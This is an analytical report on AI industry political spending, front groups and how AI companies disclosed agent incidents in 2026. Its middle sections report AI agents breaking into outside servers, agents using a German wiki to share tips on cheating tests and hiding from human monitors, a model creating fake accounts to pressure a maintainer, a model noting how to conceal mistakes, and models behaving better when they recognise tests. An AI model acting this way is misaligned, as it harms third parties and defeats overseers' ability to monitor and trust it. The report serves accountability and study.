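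## AI industry money in politics and the groups it pays for

AI companies that weakened their safety promises blamed competition. One test of their sincerity is whether they support laws that bind their rivals too. Outsiders can check this by looking at what each company and its leaders fund, since few donors would spend millions electing legislators who plan to pass laws those donors oppose.

### Two networks and their donors

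Most of the money goes to super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Some nonprofits can also campaign on political issues and may keep their donors secret. Each of the two main AI political networks has both kinds of organisation.

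The larger network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with a promised $100 million for AI-friendly politicians in both parties, Fortune (2025) reported. Its main super PAC had received $75.8 million by 30 June 2026, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which owns a stake in OpenAI, gave a combined $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. They had promised $50 million, but *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that they backed out of the second half. Leading the Future declined to comment. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Gizmodo.

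Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million himself. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that covers a group's other costs can free its other donors' money for campaigns.

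| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm ($50 million); the Brockmans ($25 million) | Anthropic ($40 million or more) |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Stated aim | Light regulation, with one national standard that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no federal law that overrides the states |

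### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, by Sledge's count, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, which sets safety and reporting requirements for the largest AI developers. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) gives slightly higher figures, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public First for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

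Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get an opponent of regulation for its $8 million. Sledge says the network is modelled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a huge fund, punished politicians who favoured strict rules and rewarded friendly ones in both parties. Following that strategy, Leading the Future may have wanted Bores's defeat to warn other legislators against writing bills like the RAISE Act. But the campaign also made Bores and his law far better known.

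### What happened in November

The networks became cautious after the primaries. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. By then the public had turned against AI data centres, and voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on election day, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats.

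Sataua went through the most competitive races, including these four.

| Race | Candidate with AI money | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, South Carolina | Darline Graham, Republican | $4.8 million from American Mission and a super PAC that promotes data centres | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Senate, Nebraska | Pete Ricketts, Republican | $274,000 from Public First's Republican arm | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
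| House, Florida 25th | Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | $260,000 from Leading the Future's Democratic arm | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| | Scott Singer, Republican | $857,000 from Public First's Republican arm | Lost to Moskowitz |
| House, Montana 1st | Aaron Flint, Republican | $590,000 from American Mission | Conceded, 45.7% to 51.5% |

Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", so the industry's support may have hurt her. Public First described the night as a crushing blow to the industry's efforts against regulation. But most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races lost, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. The results are better evidence of how voters felt about the two parties than of what they think of AI safety laws. In Florida, the pro-safeguards network's candidate lost to the candidate backed by its rival.

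Both networks can still advertise a good record. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) explains how super PACs inflate their win rates by giving small sums to candidates who are sure to win. Fairshake reported winning 86 of 93 races. White counted 74 wins in the 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, and 10 in the 18 where the outcome was in doubt. Leading the Future spent most of its roughly $10 million for the general election on safe seats. It has just over $20 million left, which it can use to try to influence the Congress that will decide whether to override state AI laws.

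### What the companies wanted from state laws

State legislatures have written the main American safety rules for frontier AI, so the companies have had to take positions on state bills. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models plan for catastrophic risks and let the state sue them over a disaster. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, supported the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

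A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed, but OpenAI did not, and asked him to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements instead.

Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would pre-empt state AI rules. They argue that companies cannot work under a "patchwork" of 50 different laws. The complaint is reasonable, and a national standard could be stricter than anything a state has passed. It could also be weaker, as with the 1965 law that spared cigarette makers the stronger warnings regulators wanted. Its content therefore matters, but Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that Build American AI and its affiliates had never given concrete details of the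 standard they want. Until they do, they are in effect asking to remove state rules without replacing them.

In the spring of 2026, after its own employees objected, OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. It also suggested SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act as models for a federal law, an approach that its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, called "reverse federalism". Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes how Leading the Future's network followed. Build American AI endorsed SB 315, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act while it was spending millions to defeat the bill's author.

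Under the odds rule, these endorsements differ in value. OpenAI backed SB 315 while legislators could still vote it down. Build American AI endorsed the bill only after it had passed, and Leading the Future came to support the RAISE Act only after it had become law, so neither endorsement could harm the network's interests. The candidates the network supports are better evidence of what it wants. In October it was still supporting Andy Barr, a Republican running for the Senate in Kentucky who favours blocking state AI laws, and two other Republicans whose websites oppose "heavy-handed" regulation. Leading the Future answers that it supports federal rules and opposes only those that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development".

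### Does Leading the Future speak for OpenAI?

OpenAI stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, that the Brockmans had given to Leading the Future in a personal capacity and that the company neither directed the group nor could see into its operations. It said it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that no outside political group represented its views. It also condemned astroturfing, the practice of making a paid campaign look like a spontaneous public movement.

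The election filings support the narrow claim, since they list the Brockmans as donors and not OpenAI. Critics often don't distinguish between a company's donations and those of people connected with it. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign asking politicians to refuse the network's money, says "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC, though the donors were people connected with those companies. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) likewise lists OpenAI among the companies and individuals that together gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors.

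OpenAI's claim to be separate from the network is weaker. Lehane advised on setting up Leading the Future. According to Transformer, people in AI policy believe he picked Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor the network denied this when asked. A month before OpenAI's statement, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, texted a Transformer reporter that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that its two leaders make all the decisions. OpenAI said Lehane was consulted at the start and has no current role, and that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

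Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. Outsiders can't confirm this from public records because Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors. But the Brockmans fund the group indirectly through Leading the Future, which had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025.

A company president's donations also carry more weight than other employees' do. Obsolete, a publication critical of OpenAI, quotes Brockman as telling *WIRED* that his political gifts served the company's mission. It also quotes a Washington policy strategist saying that congressional offices routinely describe Leading the Future's wishes as what "OpenAI wants". In September Brockman signed the White House accord on OpenAI's behalf, promising independent auditors, while a group he had helped fund was working to elect opponents of binding rules. Signing the accord and funding the group are compatible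 if he thinks voluntary measures are enough, but they are harder to reconcile with his company's calls for federal safety legislation.

Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed to counter Leading the Future, Fearn reported. Nearly all of that came from one research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who gave another $200,000 to a group supporting Bores. He said that years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. People who listed OpenAI as their employer also gave about $220,000 directly to Bores and two other candidates. These sums are tiny compared with those from Brockman, OpenAI's president, and a few donors cannot represent thousands of colleagues. Still, they spent their own money opposing their president's cause, which suggests they were sincere.

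### Which groups hide who pays?

Leading the Future's super PACs are not front groups, because anyone can look up their donors. But a voter who sees an advertisement from "American Mission", or from "Defending Our Values" on the other side, will probably not check who paid for it.

Campaign Legal Center, a group that works for stricter campaign finance rules, accuses the super PACs of also hiding where their money goes. Its complaint to the FEC of 5 May 2026 alleges that they broke the law by paying nearly everything to shell companies. Think Big had paid 96.8% of its spending, over $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had paid 94.4%, over $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day and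 give mail centres as their addresses. By late October the total had passed $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by *The Intercept*. Leading the Future did not answer *The Intercept*'s questions.

In *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Campaign Legal Center guesses that the real suppliers wanted to avoid publicity, since political consultants usually work for only one party. If so, the arrangement hides advertising firms, not backers. The FEC has not ruled on the complaint and may not do so for years. NOTUS reported in May that, for more than a year, the agency had lacked enough commissioners to open investigations.

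Build American AI is closer to a front group. It claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, and later nearly a million. Transformer found that it spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to help America "beat China" by leaving their contact details, or roughly a dollar for each of the first half-million names. The supporters are real people, and some may care about the cause, but a legislator who hears of a grassroots movement will imagine people who organised themselves. The group did not address Transformer's questions about it.

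In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in *WIRED* that marketing agencies working for Build American AI were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat of Chinese AI. Lorenz learned this when an agency offered her the work. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, stressed in its summary of her findings that the posts did not disclose who had paid for them. OpenAI told *WIRED* that it had no corporate affiliation with Build American AI and had not funded it.

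The best-documented deception involves accounts on the social network X. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, of the watchdog The Midas Project, traced two of them to Build American AI. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who worry about AI. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of those people and posted a picture of an assault rifle with a threatening caption. Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind the anonymous accounts, but it is unclear how much the group knew about what the vendor posted. Though not organisations, the accounts did what a front group does, and "John Doomer" also invented a violent opponent of the industry. Days earlier, OpenAI had told political groups not to use such tactics.

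### The news site with no reporters

The evidence is thinner in the case of Acutus, a news site that launched in December 2025 without naming an owner, editor or reporter. *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston, 2026) investigates the site, starting with an email from a "Michael Chen", who wanted written answers from Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode. Johnston could find no such journalist. He ran the site's 94 articles through a detection program, which classed 69% as entirely written by AI and another 28% as partly written by AI. The site's public code included a button for generating a story and references to an "AI interviewer".

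Johnston then tried to find out who was behind the site. Patrick Hynes, the president of a public relations firm, was one of the few people who had shared its articles. The firm's client list included Targeted Victory, a consultancy whose chief executive co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future. Johnston inferred from these links that the super PAC appeared to be funding the site, but he qualified this with "if I'm right". Landymore, who covered the story for *Futurism*, called the links to OpenAI circumstantial and got no reply from the company.

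In a reply that Obsolete reproduces, Leading the Future said, "We were not aware of this platform until we saw the article". It added that a vendor seemed to have used Acutus without its knowledge and that it had dismissed the vendor. The reply confirms a connection, but nobody has shown that the network paid for the site or chose its articles. Only about 15% of the articles concerned AI, and others favoured drug makers, cryptocurrency firms and Republican candidates. Acutus therefore looks more like a service for a public relations firm's various clients than a front group for one industry. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) points out that the denials could be damage control or could be true, since chains of vendors let everyone involved say they did not know.

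Johnston's article also mentions an accusation that OpenAI secretly organised a children's safety coalition. He gives no details, so the mention is weak evidence.

### How critics were treated

Some of this activity targeted individuals. John Sherman, a campaigner on AI risk, said on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the danger. Acutus then named the clients of his unrelated video business and reported that it had asked them whether they would keep working with him. Johnston says that an anonymous X account had also targeted him, so he has a personal grievance about the activity he describes.

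Calvin had faced more direct pressure in 2025. That October, he wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding documents about SB 53, a bill Encode was supporting. The Midas Project received a subpoena too. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had supported Musk in court and that the company wanted to know who was funding Encode. Companies in lawsuits are entitled to ask such questions. But Kwon's reply does not explain the subpoena to The Midas Project, which had taken no part in the case, and a small nonprofit's emails about a state bill would reveal little about Musk.

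The industry's defenders also complain about hidden money. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public hostility to AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". When Transformer questioned Leamer for an earlier article, *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, he answered by listing the publication's links to Open Philanthropy and other funders concerned with AI risk. Readers should know about those links and may want to be skeptical of Transformer's choice of targets, but the links do not change what Leamer wrote in his text messages.

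### Anthropic's money under the same test

Like Build American AI, Public First Action can keep its donors' names private. Anthropic announced its gifts to Public First Action, so the group is not a front for Anthropic. But the group plays down the connection when it presents its work as a fight against "Big Tech". Transformer noted that the group's only disclosed donor, Anthropic, was a technology company then worth $380 billion.

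Anthropic's spending at least matches its public statements. It has argued that one careful company can achieve little alone, and it funds Public First Action, which wants rules for all AI companies. Amodei has called federal pre-emption "too blunt", and Public First Action opposes it. Without pre-emption, Anthropic remains subject to whatever laws the 50 states may pass, which an ordinary company would rather avoid.

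Anthropic could also profit from the rules it supports. A law like SB 53 makes every large developer publish a safety framework. Anthropic had published one since 2023, so complying took less work for it than for a rival starting from nothing. Stricter rules would also help a company that markets itself as the careful choice, just as DuPont stood to gain a market for its substitutes from a ban on CFCs. The $40 million in donations is about 0.004% of Anthropic's value, which Campaign Legal Center now puts at close to $1 trillion. That is like $4 to someone with $100,000, and an insincere company that expected to gain from regulation might spend as much. The donations are therefore moderate evidence that Anthropic wants the laws it asks for, but weak evidence about why. Its motives would be clearer if it supported a rule that hurt it more than its competitors.

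In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed a public letter warning about AI. The consumer group Public Citizen responded with *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*, which accused the signatories of fighting to weaken or block critical safeguards at the same time. The charge fits a company that asks for rules in general but opposes each one that reaches a vote. OpenAI came close to that in 2024 and 2025 but had changed its position by the summer of 2026, regardless of what its president was funding. The charge fits Anthropic poorly. A letter signed by dozens of companies makes careful and careless ones look alike, as the chemical industry's shared safety code did, and Public Citizen's reply has the same effect because it condemns all the signatories together.

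## How AI companies disclose accidents and harm

How a company reports its own accidents is evidence of whether it will disclose information it would rather keep private, just as its political spending is evidence of the rules it wants. Cigarette makers kept their findings about smoke private for decades. AI companies have had less time to hide anything, but they had many accidents and harms to report in 2026.

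Most of the year's known accidents involved agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and happened while companies were training or testing them.

| Case | Happened | Company knew | Those affected knew | Public knew | First to speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents use a German wiki as a message board | From mid-May, for about two months | Weeks before September, according to employees | Moderators were deleting pages in June | Early September | Reuters and independent researchers |
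| OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September, when OpenAI emailed | About 24 September | Australian government |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 18 to 19 July | Hugging Face detected it without OpenAI's help | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| 19 cases on OpenAI's reporting page | Mostly May and June | Often months later | Unclear in most cases | From 16 September to 16 October | OpenAI, in most cases |
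| Anthropic model attacks a software project in a British government test | July | Unclear | Unclear | Detailed accounts in October | The testers and Anthropic |
| Google penalises a model's written reasoning by mistake | Unclear | Unclear | Affected only Google's own model | 13 October | Google |

### Hugging Face spoke first

On 16 July 2026, the hosting company Hugging Face reported in *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. The company had already contacted law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible.

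Reuters, in a report carried by CTech as *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, cited two people who said OpenAI recognised the agent as its own only after Hugging Face's post. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but would not name them. In August, an OpenAI security engineer confirmed at a conference that the company had recognised its agent only after the post, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

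OpenAI told the public on 21 July, and later stressed that this was the day after it had started working with Hugging Face. That was quick, but the break-in had begun ten days earlier and Hugging Face had already contained it. A company can promptly report everything it notices and still be late because it was not watching closely enough. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. His praise carries some weight because his company was the one harmed.

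More victims then emerged. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported on 28 July that Modal, a cloud computing company, had confirmed an intrusion affecting one of its customers. According to Insurance Journal (2026), OpenAI said the agents had compromised four accounts at four other companies. A growing list is only weak evidence of concealment, because honest investigators also find more victims as they work, but it is a good reason to treat a company's first disclosure as a minimum.

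On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside research groups published their own, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI set the terms of the outside review. The three reviewers had a few days on site and could examine roughly the week of the Hugging Face break-in, which left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued afterwards. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the review to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage.

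### The wiki that OpenAI left out

*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters reported it. For about two months, agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming site, to swap tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Independent researchers called the Nightingale collective counted more than 15,000 edits. The edits stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses looked at the site, so the researchers inferred that staff had found the agents and shut them down.

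Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any company lawyers had pressed them, but that denial does not cover executives.

OpenAI gave its reasons in a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full. It said it had treated misalignment, meaning a model's failure to follow its developers' intentions, mostly as a research question for technical publications, and had considered the wiki case similar to examples it had already shared. This is partly believable, because anyone may edit the wiki and the agents did not have to break in.

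But after the Hugging Face attack, two Democratic members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer. By the odds rule, silence when legislators ask directly counts against a company much more than silence about a minor mishap, which hardly counts at all.

On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites. At Vanderbilt University, they had left traces, including one person's access key, in a log that anyone could read. OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents had targeted other sites but had released details only about Hugging Face.

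### Why Australia waited until September

The best record of any of these cases comes from Australia, where a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament in November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timing from them.

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past training and testing runs. OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after finding it. The email went to an address meant for tips from the public, and staff first saw it the following afternoon.

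The Australian government was slow too. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. When the government announced the breach, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

OpenAI had not noticed the break-in for up to 54 of the 83 days. The remaining 29 or more days are harder to excuse. Security researchers often delay publishing a flaw so that the owner can fix it before criminals find out, but this does not justify delaying a private warning to the owner. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the weakness still existed, so others could have exploited it throughout that time.

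In OpenAI's favour, it told Services Australia about a break-in that the agency had not discovered. Its email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and said OpenAI had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. However, the wiki story had broken less than a week earlier and outsiders were already searching for other traces of OpenAI's agents, so silence had become risky. It is unclear whether this affected when OpenAI sent the email.

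In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October and that the company conceded it had botched its handling of the case.

### OpenAI's reporting page

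On 16 September OpenAI published rules for disclosing misalignment, along with six cases. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the company's disclosure procedure. Any employee may flag a case for the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI says it will publish within six business days if the case is ready and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. More complex cases, generally those involving third parties, will take longer. The shortest deadlines therefore apply mostly to accidents that affected nobody outside OpenAI, and another Medicare breach would probably take longer to disclose. An employee who disagrees with a decision about whether to disclose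 a case can appeal to senior leaders, but that would not help if those leaders wanted to keep the case secret.

By 16 October the page listed 19 cases. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The four cases OpenAI added that week were all from June, and it had not known about three of them until August or September. The newest case on the page was from 6 October, so OpenAI published it within ten days. The earlier delays may therefore have come from a backlog, but one quick report is not enough to tell.

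Many of these reports describe embarrassing incidents that outsiders would probably never have learned about otherwise. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing, in one report, that a model had left itself notes about concealing mistakes. But it started the page only after journalists and researchers had exposed the wiki case, and it still decides which cases to publish.

### What Anthropic and Google reported

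After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reported three cases in which its own models had hacked outside companies. It said a contractor, Irregular, had mistakenly given the models internet access during tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that another developer had blamed the same contractor for the same mistake. Irregular said it had fixed the problem. Both Anthropic and OpenAI later acknowledged that their incidents had gone further than they first reported, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Anthropic deserves less credit than if it had disclosed first, because disclosure is easier once a rival has taken most of the attention.

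Anthropic's other major incident happened in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, so the company could not have kept it quiet. In July the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a task with internet access on and safeguards against hacking off. The model attacked a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In October, Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. That is unusually blunt for a company describing its own product, but the institute could have published the facts itself.

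The institute did so that month in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. It reported that the attack caused no harm, and that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. If those models behaved better only because they recognised a test, the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

Google had more freedom to say nothing about its mistake, since no victim or journalist was about to reveal it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on 13 October, disclosed that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to a model's written reasoning. The model then mentioned shortcuts less often, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The disclosure did Google little harm, though, because nobody outside the company had suffered and the mistake illustrated why Google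 normally avoids such penalties.

Google's report and most of the cases on OpenAI's page were voluntary disclosures, in that no outsider seemed likely to reveal them. A victim's announcement led to OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and journalists forced its admission about the wiki. At least one report was legally required, but it went to a regulator.

### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have each written reporting deadlines for the most capable AI models.

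| Law | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety incidents as the law defines them | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred |
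| The EU's AI Act | Serious incidents involving models that pose "systemic risk" | 15 days, or two days for the most severe |

Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project told Nolan that the American laws would not cover events such as the wiki case. Under California's definition, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer, that can count without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

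California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. A company could therefore obey the law without the public learning anything about a particular accident.

The European rules are broader. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed sets the deadlines, including five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the German wiki, but would not say when. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI had answered the EU while stonewalling Congress. If OpenAI sent the report before Reuters published, it took the case seriously enough to tell a regulator while leaving the public uninformed.

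Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

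The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the law is weakest during testing, when most of these accidents happened.

### Why more reported accidents may not mean more danger

It is tempting to rank companies by the number of accidents they report. But that number depends on three things:

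*accidents reported = accidents that happen × share the company detects × share it publishes*

Suppose one company has 40 accidents, detects 75% of them and publishes 90% of those, so it reports 27. A second company has 100 accidents, detects 20% of them and publishes 25% of those, so it reports 5. A reader who saw only the reported totals would think the second company was much safer.

OpenAI's search through its old logs raised the share of accidents it detected, which made its record look worse. A company that never searched would have fewer old cases to publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that, because its list relies mostly on public reports, it cannot rule out much more severe cases that companies missed or kept to themselves. The list includes two incidents that companies shared anonymously. Anonymity makes it easier for companies to be candid, much as secret grades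 did for nuclear plants, but it prevents outsiders from comparing them.

Companies also run different numbers of agents, and one that runs ten times as many should expect more accidents even if each run is equally safe. A fairer comparison would use accidents per million runs, grouped by severity. It would also state what share of runs the company had checked, since a company that checks few runs may report a low rate because it missed accidents.

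Cases that outsiders discover independently give a rough idea of how much a company misses or withholds. If a company had already published eight of ten such cases, its reporting would look fairly complete. Neither the Hugging Face break-in nor the wiki activity had appeared in OpenAI's reports before outsiders described it. Two cases are too few to calculate a rate, and they may be unrepresentative because journalists have little reason to investigate cases a company has already published. If outsiders keep finding accidents, they can test OpenAI's reporting better by checking whether each one is on the company's page.

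Customers and regulators should punish AI companies for late warnings and concealed accidents rather than for each accident they report. Punishing every report would give companies an incentive to look for fewer accidents.

### Lawsuits over harm to users

The accidents with agents mostly affected other organisations' computers. Separate claims concern whether OpenAI told people who used ChatGPT, its chatbot, the truth about the chatbot's dangers.

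Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states sued on 14 October. Tech Policy Press described the suits in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

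These are allegations, and a complaint presents one side's selection of the facts. Even an authentic transcript of ChatGPT giving terrible advice would not establish that the advice caused what followed. So many people use the chatbot that some would come to harm whatever it told them. Lawyers would need to examine the individual case, and researchers to compare similar people who did and did not use ChatGPT, as Doll and Hill did with smokers and nonsmokers.

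Proof of harm also would not show that OpenAI knew of the danger when it called ChatGPT safe. OpenAI's reply doesn't settle the matter either, because its protections could be the best in the industry and still fail often, or OpenAI could have added them after the harm the states describe.

Internal documents could answer some of these questions. The most useful would be dated test results showing how often a model gave dangerous answers to people in distress, especially if OpenAI had them before it called the product safe. Warnings from staff would also matter, as would records of who read them and what those readers decided. Evidence that managers had rejected a working safeguard because it reduced use of the product would be much more damaging than evidence that engineers had tried one and found it ineffective. The documents could also help OpenAI if they showed that its tests had found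 little danger and that it had acted quickly on complaints.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may see some of these documents before any jury does. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

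Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

A subpoena lets the FTC compare what the companies said about safety with what their staff knew, which readers of a safety report cannot do. It does not mean the FTC has found wrongdoing. The agency normally keeps the documents it collects confidential during an investigation, so the public may see little unless the agency brings a case.

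The state lawsuits could reveal more, but they could also end in settlements that keep the files private. Tobacco and e-cigarette companies' papers reached public archives partly because states insisted on disclosure when they settled. The attorneys general suing OpenAI could ask for the same.

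## AI companies that warn about their own products

Tobacco and oil companies told the public that the dangers of their products were unproven while their own scientists were reporting that they were probably real. Several AI companies now do almost the reverse, warning that what they are building could become catastrophic. Admissions of harm normally deserve more weight than reassurances, but AI companies may be an exception, because companies that call their products dangerously powerful are also telling customers and investors that the products are powerful.

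### Amodei's two essays

The warnings grew sharper in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman had paused OpenAI's training after the attack. He later said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". Also in July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 people. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask for a slowdown.

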